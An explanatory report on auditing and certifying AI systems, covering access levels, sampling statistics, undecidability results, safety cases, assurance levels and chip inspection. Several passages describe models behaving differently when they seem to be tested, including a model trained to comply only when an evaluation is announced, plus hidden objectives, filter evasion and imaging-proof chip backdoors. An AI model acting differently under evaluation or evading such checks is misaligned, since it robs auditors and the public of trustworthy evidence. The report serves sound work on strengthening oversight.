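# Inspecting and testing AI systems for compliance certification

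## Audits, certificates and the parts of an AI system

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system and the company behind it by someone independent of that company. The auditor checks whether the company's claims about the system are true and whether the company has met the rules that apply to it. If the findings are good enough, an authorised body may issue a certificate, a formal statement that a defined system or organisation met a defined standard at a defined time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than financial statements, consumer products and food supply chains. It proposes audits of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose systems.

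In December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised the White House that they would "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The promise is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

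The companies' commitments leave open what those auditors would examine. Under the accord that the companies signed in September, the outside auditor assesses whether a company's own controls are working (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), while under the December wording the auditor monitors the models. An auditor could do the first job entirely by working with documents and staff, and the second entirely by typing requests into a chatbot. There is also no agreed standard for a rigorous AI audit that could settle the question, as Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in September 2026.

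### What an inspector could look at

The central part of a product like ChatGPT or Claude is a model, which consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure that uses them to turn input into output. Training sets the weights by repeatedly adjusting them to improve the model's output on a large body of examples. Inference means using the finished weights to respond to a request.

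The weights are the obvious first thing for an inspector to examine, because they are stored in a file and largely determine what the model can do. However, the file contains only billions of unlabeled numbers.

Customers use the weights through software that the company builds around them. This software includes the system prompt (instructions the model receives before every conversation), filters on requests and replies, rules that route a request to one of several models, tools such as web search, and a memory of earlier sessions. A change to any of these can change what the system does even if the weights stay the same. Brundage and colleagues call this configuration drift. They warn that an auditor may test a staging version and report on it as if customers were using it.

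Training data and training code show how the weights were produced. An inspector would examine them for information that is hard to get from the finished model, such as whether a certain collection of documents was used in training or what the developer changed between two saved versions.

Both training and inference run on specialised chips in data centres. An inspector has reason to count the chips and ask what each was used for, because a company could run a large training job, or use a powerful model internally, without announcing it. Brundage and colleagues point out that a company unable to account for its computing may not understand its activities, or may be trying to mislead the auditor.

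Finally, an audit can cover the people and procedures that govern release, including who can stop a launch, who wrote the safety report and what they stood to gain. Board minutes, approval emails, incident reports and interviews can all provide evidence. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than an auditor with none, and that auditors primarily need access to people. That may be overstated, but it fits the point in *Frontier AI Auditing* that knowing how a company produces its documents helps an auditor decide how far to trust them.

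*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) had already sorted the ways of checking a developer's claims into institutions, software and hardware. The 2026 proposal adds a warning about auditors who examine one part well and generalise from it, a mistake it calls an abstraction error. A company may keep its flagship chatbot under tight control while running an internal tool with much broader permissions. Or it may guard the public interface carefully but the stored weights poorly, so that a thief can take the weights and run them without the filters. A clean finding about the chatbot or the interface would still be true, but readers would be wrong to apply it to the whole company.

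### From standard to certificate

Inspection, testing, audit, certification and accreditation are easy to run together. A slot machine in Nevada helps to separate them.

Certification begins with a standard. Under the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2026), a gaming machine's theoretical payout must be at least 75 percent of the money wagered, for each wager it offers, and the percentage must be mathematically demonstrable. The percentage can be calculated without playing the machine. For example, a one-dollar machine that pays 10 dollars on one play in 20 and 2 dollars on one play in five returns an average of 10/20 + 2/5 = 0.90 dollars per dollar wagered, so it passes.

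Inspection means examining the product itself. The state's Gaming Control Board, for example, can demand up to two working gaming machines, take them apart and destroy electronic components while doing so. Testing means running the product to see what it does. The Board's chair can have a new machine tried out in a casino for up to 180 days. During the trial, the manufacturer may not modify the machine without written approval, and neither the manufacturer nor the casino may play it.

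An audit checks claims against evidence, and may use both inspections and tests. To establish exactly what is being claimed, Nevada has the Board's laboratory write an explanation of how the machine operates, and the manufacturer then has 15 business days to correct it or to certify, under penalty of perjury, that it is right. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming a specific claim like this one and "evaluation" for measuring what a system or company is like, and they include both in auditing.

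Certification is the formal statement issued at the end of the process. In Nevada, private laboratories inspect and certify gaming machines, and the Gaming Control Board relies on their results as far as it can, according to *Nevada Gaming Control Board Issues Gaming Technology Approval Guidelines*, a note by the law firm Lewis Roca on the state's 2024 guidelines. The state still gives the final approval. Accreditation is official recognition that a laboratory or auditor is competent and independent enough to do this work. Nevada calls its version registration, and a provision of the *2022 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2022) requires the Gaming Commission to set the qualifications for it.

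The Board keeps a list of approved machines, and anyone who operates an unapproved or significantly modified one faces discipline under the *2020 Nevada Revised Statutes* (2020). According to the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Gaming Device Submission Instructions* (2026), state law also lets the Board inspect all gaming devices, so it can spot-check machines after approving them. A manufacturer who learns that an approved machine no longer complies has three business days to notify the Board.

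The Nevada Gaming Commission's rules state that approval of a gambling machine does not certify its safety, a limit that matters to anyone who hopes for a certificate of safe AI. A gambler can rely on the payout rules but should not read the approval as a promise that the cabinet will never give an electric shock.

### How far inside the auditor can see

Auditors of AI systems describe their access in terms borrowed from software and security testing. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the system and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigned to words it did not output, or some of the intermediate numbers it computed while producing a reply. White-box access is full access to the model, so the auditor can read the weights, trace any internal computation and retrain the model to see how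 it changes.

Definitions of white-box access vary. Brundage and colleagues include the training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) uses the term for access to the weights, the training procedure and the source code, but typically not the data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) has a separate term, outside-the-box access, for additional information about how a company developed and deployed the system. It also describes de facto white-box access, in which auditors can run any analysis on a model but cannot copy its weights. Readers of a report that mentions only "white-box access" therefore cannot tell whether auditors had access to the training data.

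*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access, the weakest form of access, is the minimum an audit needs. It gives auditors concrete evidence about the particular system under audit without requiring a theory of how the system works inside. AI is also unusually well suited to this kind of study because an auditor can put a question to a model thousands of times, which is hard to do with a company's human hiring managers.

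The paper also says that results from such audits are guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. Later evidence casts doubt on this claim. In August 2026, according to Krywko, the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave leading models the same tasks while varying the identity of the person asking, and the models' behaviour changed with that identity. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when users appeared to work at AI companies.

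### Why a slot machine is easier

Nevada's 75 percent rule works because someone specified what the machine pays and how often. No one specifies a language model's behaviour this way, because it results from the data and training procedure that the developers choose. They may publish a description of how they want the model to behave, but the model may not match that description, so an auditor cannot use it as a payout table. The auditor cannot calculate on paper how often the model gives dangerous advice, and has to measure it by testing the model.

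Testers cannot measure a model's behaviour on every possible input because there are too many. A model that reads text in pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000^10, or about 10^47, possible inputs that are only ten pieces long, and real requests can run to many thousands of pieces. Most of these inputs are gibberish, but the rest are still far too many to test. Good behaviour in one setting also does not reliably carry over to another. Brundage and colleagues note that a model that refuses harmful requests in an isolated chat may still enable harm as part of an agent, a system that carries out a series of many actions using software tools.

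AI companies constantly adjust their models and the surrounding software. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that a conclusion that was accurate on the day of the audit can become misleading within days or weeks. AI companies face no restriction comparable to the one in Nevada, where a gambling machine manufacturer needs written approval before changing the software that decides wins and losses, though it can usually change the artwork freely.

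### How many clean checks are enough

An auditor can neither calculate the failure rate nor try every input, so they have to sample. In the basic case, the same formula applies to requests sent to a model, chips in a data centre and entries in a training log.

Suppose a fault is present in a fraction p of cases, and that a check on a faulty case always catches it. A single check on a randomly chosen case then misses the fault with probability 1-p. If the checks are independent, these probabilities multiply, and the chance that n checks all miss is

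(1-p)^n

If the auditor wants this chance to be no more than 5 percent, (1-p)^n must be at most 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1-p) ≤ ln(0.05) ≈ -3. When p is small, ln(1-p) is very nearly -p, so n must be at least about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three.

If an auditor runs 300 real requests drawn at random and finds no misbehaviour, the auditor can state with 95 percent confidence that the system misbehaves on fewer than 1 request in 100, a bound found by dividing 3 by the sample size. This means that if the true rate were 1 in 100 or higher, a sample of 300 would show no misbehaviour less than 5 percent of the time. However, a system that handles a million requests a day could pass this check and still misbehave thousands of times daily.

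| True frequency of the fault | Clean checks needed for 95% confidence that it is rarer | Chance that 300 checks all miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 97% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 99.97% |

The amount of testing needed to be confident that a system doesn't have a fault grows in proportion to the fault's rarity. This makes certification difficult, because the faults people fear most from AI are rare.

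All of this rests on two assumptions. One is that the auditor draws the checks at random from the cases the certificate covers. Three hundred questions that the auditor invents or the developer picks are not a random sample of what customers type. If the system also treats auditors differently from customers, as the Transluce experiment suggests it sometimes will, adding more recognisable audit questions will not make them a random sample of ordinary use.

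The other assumption is that the checks are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help the auditor predict the result of the next. Three hundred rewordings of a single question are far from independent. A model that handles the first version well will probably handle the rest well too, so three hundred clean results give the auditor little more evidence than the first few.

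## What a certificate could claim about safety or alignment

After 300 clean checks, an auditor can claim that one specific kind of misbehaviour is rarer than 1 in 100 in one specific population of requests. Many readers of a certificate would rather see the sentence "this system is aligned". Alignment means, roughly, that an AI system does what people intend it to do and does not pursue some other aim. The sentence leaves unspecified which people, which version of the system and which situations are meant. It is also unclear what would prove it false. If the model lies to a customer, the developer can call this an isolated lapse in an aligned system, and the auditor has no agreed rule for deciding whether that is right.

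Exact rules of behaviour would remove the vagueness, but tests alone could not establish that a model follows the rules in every situation. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats this as a problem of telling hypotheses apart. One model might always follow the rules, while another follows them only when the input looks like a test. On every test that the second model recognises, both give the same answers with the same probabilities, so no way of scoring those answers can distinguish them.

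To show that such a model can exist, Santos-Grueiro trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, to comply perfectly when a prompt announced an evaluation. Its behaviour diverged when the prompt only implied one. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce this pattern, but not how common it is in commercial models. Santos-Grueiro still thinks tests are valuable, because they find failures and put limits on misbehaviour under stated conditions. A certificate can report these results accurately if it names the conditions.

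### Five claims that an auditor can check

An auditor can replace the untestable sentence with several narrower ones. The wordings and numbers below are illustrations.

| Kind of claim | Example | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceiling on a dangerous capability | Skilled testers with a month and full tool access could not get the model to complete any of 50 listed cyberattack tasks | Serious attempts that fail, by testers whose methods succeed on other models | One repeatable success |
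| Bound on a stated failure | In October's customer traffic, the model revealed private data in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations | About 30,000 randomly drawn conversations with no such failure | A random sample in which the failure is clearly more frequent than the bound |
| No known hidden objectives | A search with named methods found none of the listed kinds of hidden goal | A clean result from methods that do find goals planted in similar models | A trigger, a training record or a pattern of behaviour that exposes such a goal |
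| Working safeguards | A filter covers all customer traffic and stops 99 percent of a set of known attacks | Inspection of the live configuration, and attacks by outside experts | A route around the filter, or a lower success rate on the same attacks |
| Adherence to the developer's procedures | The company completed every test its policy requires before releasing the model | Dated test results and approvals that match what staff describe in interviews | A release that came before a required test or approval |

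One success refutes the capability claim in the table, even if a hobbyist achieves it a year after the audit. To test a claim that leaks occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, the auditor needs to count leaks in a random sample, because one leaked address does not refute it.

A failed attempt to get a dangerous result may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the testers lack the skill. A capability ceiling should therefore state how hard the testers worked to bring out the model's full ability (elicitation), including how long they tried, which tools they gave the model and whether they retrained it. A ceiling without these details is hard to interpret, and it may not hold once someone builds better tools around the same model.

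The claim about hidden objectives also needs the word "known". A hidden objective is a goal that a model acquired in training and does not reveal. A search that finds nothing is evidence only against the kinds of goal it could have found, so a certificate that omits "known" claims much more than the evidence supports.

Claims about procedures are probably the easiest to check, since companies keep records of approvals and test dates. They are also the furthest from what the public wants to know, because a company can follow a weak policy perfectly. A model may also cross a company's warning threshold while the risk remains low. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined Anthropic's August 2026 account of the risks from AI that automates AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic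 risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The same models could therefore have been certified as low-risk but not as below the threshold.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

A 1953 theorem by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice seems to undermine even the narrower claims about what a system will do. It shows that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given behavioural property, meaning one that depends only on what the program outputs for each input. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either every program has or none has. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's description, such as how many lines of code it has, and these are often easy to check.

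The proof builds on an older result by Alan Turing, who showed that no procedure can decide for every program whether it eventually stops or runs forever. Suppose a perfect checker could tell whether any given program would ever print a forbidden sentence. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P silently and then, if P stops, prints the forbidden sentence. The new program would print the sentence if and only if P stops, so running the checker on it would reveal whether P stops. This would work for every P, which Turing proved impossible, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

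*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) applies the theorem to AI and concludes that no procedure can decide, for an arbitrary AI model, whether its outputs meet a non-trivial standard of alignment. The theorem rules out a procedure that works for all programs, but not a proof about a particular one. For example, an engineer can prove that a slot machine pays back at least 75 percent. The paper therefore proposes building AI systems out of operations already proved to be aligned, and requiring every system to stop after a finite number of steps. This would help only with systems built that way from the start, which today's language models are not.

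Whether a finished language model is too likely to give a forbidden reply is decidable if its replies have a maximum length. The model is a fixed network that accepts prompts up to a maximum length, and it always stops, so an auditor could in principle run every possible prompt, calculate the probability of every possible reply and check whether any forbidden reply is too likely. An agent that writes and runs its own programs is closer to the programs covered by Rice's theorem, which have no limit on running time or memory, but limiting the agent's running time and memory makes the question decidable again.

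The trouble is again that there are too many inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, the number of prompts exactly 100 words long is

100,000^100 = (10^5)^100 = 10^500

A computer that had checked a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have finished fewer than 10^36. An auditor could avoid checking prompts one by one with a proof that covers all of them, but the proof would need a mathematical definition of harm, which nobody has for ordinary conversation.

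Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that checking a single fixed, finite system is decidable but argues that it is intractable in the worst case. For systems that modify themselves, the paper proves that no algorithm can determine in general, given that a system is safe now, whether it will still be safe after its next modification. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system that has stopped changing its behaviour can have a lasting algorithmic guarantee.

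That is a strong conclusion to draw for certification, because the proof again concerns error-free guarantees for every possible system and every possible modification. Auditors usually accept weaker guarantees. They can test the new version and report how likely they are to be wrong. Rice's theorem therefore gives auditors a reason to distrust anyone selling a universal alignment checker. The size of the input space is the more practical obstacle, and it would remain even if the theorem were false.

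### When a short test is enough

Under strong assumptions, a few questions can settle whether a machine is aligned. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020), in *Value Alignment Verification*, set out to design a kind of driving test for robots, in which a small number of questions would separate aligned robots from misaligned ones. They began with a precise definition. Suppose a reward function R gives a score to each situation according to the human's values. Let V*(s) be the highest total score that anyone could expect to collect starting from situation s, and let V(s) be the total that the robot would collect. The robot is aligned to within ε if

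V*(s) - V(s) ≤ ε for every situation s

With ε = 0, the robot always does as well as possible by the human's standards.

The exact test needs two assumptions. One is that the robot is rational, meaning that it always picks actions that maximise some reward function of its own. The other is that the human's and the robot's reward functions are both weighted sums of the same known features, such as distance travelled or time spent in water. Then the only unknowns are the robot's weights, w. If the best action leads to expected feature totals a, and a worse action leads to totals b, the robot agrees with the human about this choice when

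w · (a - b) > 0

Each comparison between a best and a worse action gives one such inequality, and a rational robot that satisfies them all is aligned. Many of the inequalities follow from others, so the tester can drop those and keep a short list. The inequalities are strict to rule out a robot with all its weights at zero. Such a robot is indifferent to everything, so even terrible behaviour counts as rational for it.

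In one example, a robot crosses a small grid. The human awards 50 points for reaching a green goal and subtracts 1 point for each white square and 50 for each blue square of water. Two questions are enough to verify any rational robot on this grid. The tester asks whether the robot would rather reach the goal than wander over more white squares, and whether it would rather cross white squares than blue ones.

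Brown and colleagues also proved that two test environments are enough to verify a robot's alignment across an infinite family of environments that share the same situations and reward function, provided the tester can design the two environments and see everything the robot would do in them. In their experiments, the best tests classified robots with 100 percent accuracy in a driving simulation with a simulated human, and one of these tests had only six questions. But in a pilot with preferences from real people, accuracy was 72 percent.

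The argument depends mainly on the rationality assumption, which fails for language models. If one fixed reward function drives all of a robot's choices, a few choices reveal how it will act elsewhere. No known fixed reward function accounts for a language model's replies in this way. The Transluce experiment, in which models changed their behaviour according to who seemed to be asking, suggests that a simple one would not account for them.

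Auditors also have no agreed list of measurable features whose weighted sum captures whether a conversation was honest or harmful. Brown and colleagues call the existence of shared features their biggest assumption. They suggest that a neural network could learn the features, but an auditor would then have to check that it had learned the right ones.

The exact tests also require a robot's reward function, its estimates of future reward or its true preferences, and auditors cannot get these from a language model. They can ask the model which of two outcomes it prefers, but its reply is just another output and may not match what it does. Exact verification from a robot's actions alone is impossible even in Brown and colleagues' simple worlds, because the robot might act differently the next time it meets the same situation. Language models routinely respond differently to the same prompt because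 they normally choose their words partly at random.

### Joining claims into a safety case

A hospital or government cannot judge whether a system is safe enough to use from any single one of the five claims in the table, so someone has to combine them. In other industries, engineers do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists carmaking, healthcare and high-rise buildings among the fields that have adopted the method, and notes that engineers are meant to maintain a safety case throughout a system's life.

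Suppose a developer wants to show that outsiders cannot get serious help with cyberattacks from its model. A very short safety case might have three premises:

1. The filter stops almost all requests for such help. The evidence is several thousand attempts by skilled testers.
2. Every outside request passes through that filter. The evidence is an auditor's comparison of the tested configuration with the live one.
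3. No outsider can steal the weights and run the model without the filter. The evidence is a signed statement from the head of security.

Say the auditor is 99 percent sure of the first premise, 95 percent sure of the second and 70 percent sure of the third. The argument needs all three, so the auditor can be at most 70 percent sure that it holds. The chance that at least one premise is false is no more than 1 + 5 + 30 = 36 percent, so the auditor should be at least 64 percent sure. These limits apply whether or not the premises are independent.

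More testing of the filter would barely help, because even 99.9 percent confidence in the first premise would leave the ceiling at 70 percent. If the auditor instead inspected the security of the weights and became 95 percent sure of the third premise, confidence in the whole argument would rise to between 89 and 95 percent. If the third premise is false, the conclusion might still be true, since perhaps no thief ever tries to steal the weights, but the safety case would give no reason to believe it.

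In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One of the main weaknesses was a survey about use of the model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

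An auditor can build the weakest-premise principle into a grading system. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) proposes grading each stage of an AI system's life from 1 to 4, with the lowest grade at any stage becoming the grade for the whole system. Grade 1 means that the auditor had too little access to judge, so a company that closes one stage to the auditor gets the lowest overall grade. This removes much of the incentive to show auditors only the stages that are in good order. The drawback is that a low grade at one minor stage can hide real differences between two companies.

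### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can certify the same claim after doing very different amounts of work. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to show this difference. A level measures how much confidence an audit justifies, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
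|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Typically a few weeks | Months at least | Ongoing, over several years | Continuous |
| Access | Black-box access to several versions, the model's written reasoning, and limited internal information | Grey-box access, safety cases, samples of logs, computing records and staff interviews | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any process or decision | All of this, plus training data, tamper-evident logs and short-notice visits to facilities |
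| Methods | Tests for dangerous capabilities, brief attacks on safeguards, document review | Repeating some of the company's tests, targeted attacks, comparing policy with practice | Automated monitoring of models and computing, review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware checks, several independent audit teams, surprise inspections, rewards for whistleblowers |
| Example conclusion | Three weeks of tests found no evidence of reliable help with novel cyberattacks | The company's capability tests are reproducible, and it followed its release procedure | There were no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | The company kept to agreed limits on retraining, even allowing for attempts to cheat |
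| Cannot detect | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | Compromised monitoring or chips, collusion between several parties | Entirely new evasion methods, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |
| Estimated cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | About $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
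| January 2026 forecast of readiness | Already achievable | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues describe the costs as loose estimates with very high uncertainty. They recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The levels differ most in how far the auditor trusts the company. At AAL-1, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, but assume the company is not actively deceiving them and the parts they sample are typical. AAL-3 audits should catch most concealment, provided the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent. But Brundage and colleagues think a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high, such as in a treaty between rival countries.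 AAL-4 is meant for such cases, and its auditors assume the company is trying to cheat.

The right level therefore depends on the claim. A few weeks of outside testing can support a modest claim about what a model failed to do, but not a claim that the company has no secret, more dangerous model, because the auditor would see the same things either way.

The readiness dates were forecasts, and those for AAL-3 and AAL-4 depended on significant investment starting soon. For most of 2026, outside evaluators stayed near the bottom of the scale. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, reported that third parties had mostly tested models through external interfaces before release.

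There were exceptions. In March, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, after Anthropic gave it an unredacted version of the report. METR also sent Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI a detailed questionnaire about their models' capabilities, internal use of AI and monitoring. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the companies' answers included information that was not in their public documents.

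In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access like an employee's, and that SecureBio and Accenture were also working as evaluators. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed in November. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

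The forecast for AAL-2 was roughly right about access, though only for one company and perhaps a few months early. The November assessment was narrower than an AAL-2 audit because it concentrated on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. AAL-3 by early 2027 looks optimistic because it would require auditors to monitor all major training runs and deployments, and to be paid by someone other than the company they audit.

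## Inspecting chips and data centres

An AAL-3 audit is meant to support statements such as "the company ran no undisclosed training above an agreed size". Tests of the company's known models cannot support that statement, but inspectors can look for heavy chip and electricity use. Secret training would occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months and use a great deal of electricity.

Hardware inspection can establish how much computing power a company has, where it is, whether anyone has altered it and roughly what it has been doing, but not whether a model behaves safely. Two data centres could hold the same chips and draw the same power while one trains a model to be honest and the other trains a model to deceive. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that even a verified limit on computing power does not answer this question. Showing that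 the limit makes anyone safer requires a separate analysis.

A company could hide a training run in a data centre the auditor knows about or in one the auditor does not know about. Baker and colleagues point out that a rational cheater picks whichever option the auditor checks less well, so the audit is only about as strong as the weaker of the two checks.

### Counting the chips

Inspectors need a record of which chips a data centre should contain. A chip register would provide this by giving every advanced chip an identity number and recording its owner and location from the factory until its destruction. Inspectors could then visit a data centre and compare the chips they find with the register. An unregistered chip suggests an undeclared purchase, and a missing chip may be in use elsewhere. The visits should come at short notice, as they would under AAL-4, because the company could otherwise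 move chips out beforehand.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) propose that inspectors also install security cameras to make sure declared chips stay in place. They think such inspections could begin immediately, because the work requires physical access rather than new technology.

A complete register would be harder to build, although new chips are fairly easy to register because few factories can make them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a count of fewer than two dozen facilities for chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. But Nvidia alone shipped nearly 4 million data-centre chips that year, according to an estimate quoted by Baker and colleagues, and *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026) argues that the company grew rich without knowing where its chips went. Chips often pass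 through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before they reach a user. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports an estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. That estimate doesn't measure hidden training by American developers, but it shows how many chips can leave the recorded chain of owners.

### Seals, cameras and the nuclear example

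Inspectors also need to know whether anyone has interfered with the chips between visits. A tamper-evident device shows that someone tried to open or change it but, unlike a tamper-proof device, doesn't have to withstand the attempt. A simple example is a numbered seal on a server cabinet. Anyone with cutters can break the seal, but they should not be able to restore it unnoticed.

Nuclear inspectors work to the tamper-evident standard. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, keeps accounts of declared material and backs them up with site visits, cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. The IAEA cannot stop a government from breaking into its own plant, but it can make the break-in hard to conceal. It also checks facility designs during construction to rule out hidden rooms and pipes. Baker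 and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres, where a hidden room could hold undeclared chips.

Ansari recommends tamper evidence as the standard for AI chips too, because the protection they need depends on who might attack them. In most company audits, the opponent is a company avoiding a reporting rule, which would mostly try software tricks such as modified firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a chip). Protection then only has to make cheating more expensive than complying. A government with a specialised laboratory is a harder opponent. It could probably get into any single chip, but it would struggle to do so thousands of times without leaving traces.

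Nuclear inspectors know that uranium is not being made into a bomb if it stays sealed in its container. But a chip can do forbidden work without leaving its rack, so counting and sealing chips has to be combined with some check on how the company uses them.

### Taking a random sample apart

Seals will not reveal that someone altered a chip before it reached the data centre. Such a chip might log less work than it does or send false information about its software. Inspectors cannot take every chip apart, so they have to sample, and the formula (1-p)^n applies again. Suppose someone has altered 100 of a company's 100,000 chips, so p = 0.001. By the rule of three, the inspectors need a random sample of about 3,000 chips for a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip.

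Checking 3,000 seals or identity numbers is manageable, but detailed imaging destroys the chip. Baker and colleagues use a price of $30,000 for Nvidia's H100 chip, so imaging a sample of 3,000 would destroy $90 million worth of chips.

Inspectors can reduce the cost by first estimating how many altered chips would matter. A hundred chips provide only a thousandth of this company's computing power. If hiding a large training run required altering 5,000 chips, the share of altered chips, p, would be 0.05, and a sample of about 60 chips, costing $1.8 million, would be enough.

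These sample sizes assume that the examination never misses an alteration. If it detects an alteration with probability d, the chance of finding no altered chips in the sample becomes (1 - pd)^n. An examination that catches half of the altered chips it checks therefore needs a sample about twice as large.

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues measured how well imaging works. They removed silicon from the back of four chips and photographed the exposed layer with an electron microscope. An algorithm then compared the images with the design files. The chips came from four successive manufacturing generations, which are labelled in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer and finer technology.

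Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the researchers could not alter finished chips, so one team changed the design files instead. A second team then searched for mismatches between the chips and the files without knowing what or where they were. Each design had ten changes to its cells, the small standard circuits that carry out logical operations, making 40 changes among about 3.4 million cells.

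| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours of imaging | about 34 | about 23 | about 53 | about 36 |

Overall, 37 of the 40 changes were found. All three misses were on the newest chip tested, and today's AI chips have much finer features than that one.

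Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, reanalysed the same images with a better detection method. It missed none of the changes and gave fewer false alarms on three of the four chips. But in every chip generation they also found cells with different functions that look the same, or very nearly the same, in the images. They used such cells to design, for a small open-source processor, a backdoor that this kind of imaging would not reveal. Better imaging might distinguish some of the pairs, at a higher cost. Chip designers can also identify the lookalike cells in advance and avoid using them, which makes a clean image stronger evidence that the chip has not been altered.

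Scale is another obstacle. Imaging the area of interest on the 28-nanometre chip, about one square millimetre, took about 36 hours. At that rate, a single microscope would need 90 days to cover the same area on 60 chips. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so imaging all of it would take far longer. Baker and colleagues suggest using many microscopes in parallel and scanning only critical parts, such as the circuits that handle security.

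Ansari considers it economically implausible that even a government would alter thousands of chips one by one. The more serious threat is a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture that affects a whole production run. Almost any sample would then include an affected chip. But if the backdoor is in the design, the chip will match its design file, so inspectors would have to examine the design as well.

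### Checking which software a chip has loaded

Inspectors can check a chip's software through attestation, a signed statement produced by the chip about which software it has loaded. The statement depends on a hardware root of trust, a small set of keys and permanent start-up code that the chip's other protections rely on. In simplified form, the process has five steps:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. The public key lets anyone check the chip's signatures but not forge them.
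2. When the chip starts, its permanent code checks that the manufacturer has signed the firmware, and will not run it otherwise. This is called secure boot. Each piece of software can then check the next in the same way.
3. The chip computes a hash of each piece of software as it loads. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, which in practice changes whenever the file changes. The chip combines these hashes into one running record.
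4. The auditor sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs this number together with the record, using its secret key. Because the number is new, nobody can pass off an old answer as a current one.
5. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the record with reference values for approved software.

Attestation measures software, and the auditor has to trust the manufacturer's keys and usually its reference values too. Baker and colleagues suggest that an auditor who does not trust the manufacturer could create the reference values with the company, by simulating the start-up of a compliant chip.

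A valid answer shows that a genuine chip started up with approved software, but not what data the software then processed. It also provides no information about chips that the auditor never queried. Baker and colleagues also want proof that the approved firmware stayed in place after start-up. For example, auditors could query chips at random times, or a counter on the chip could record any period without approved firmware.

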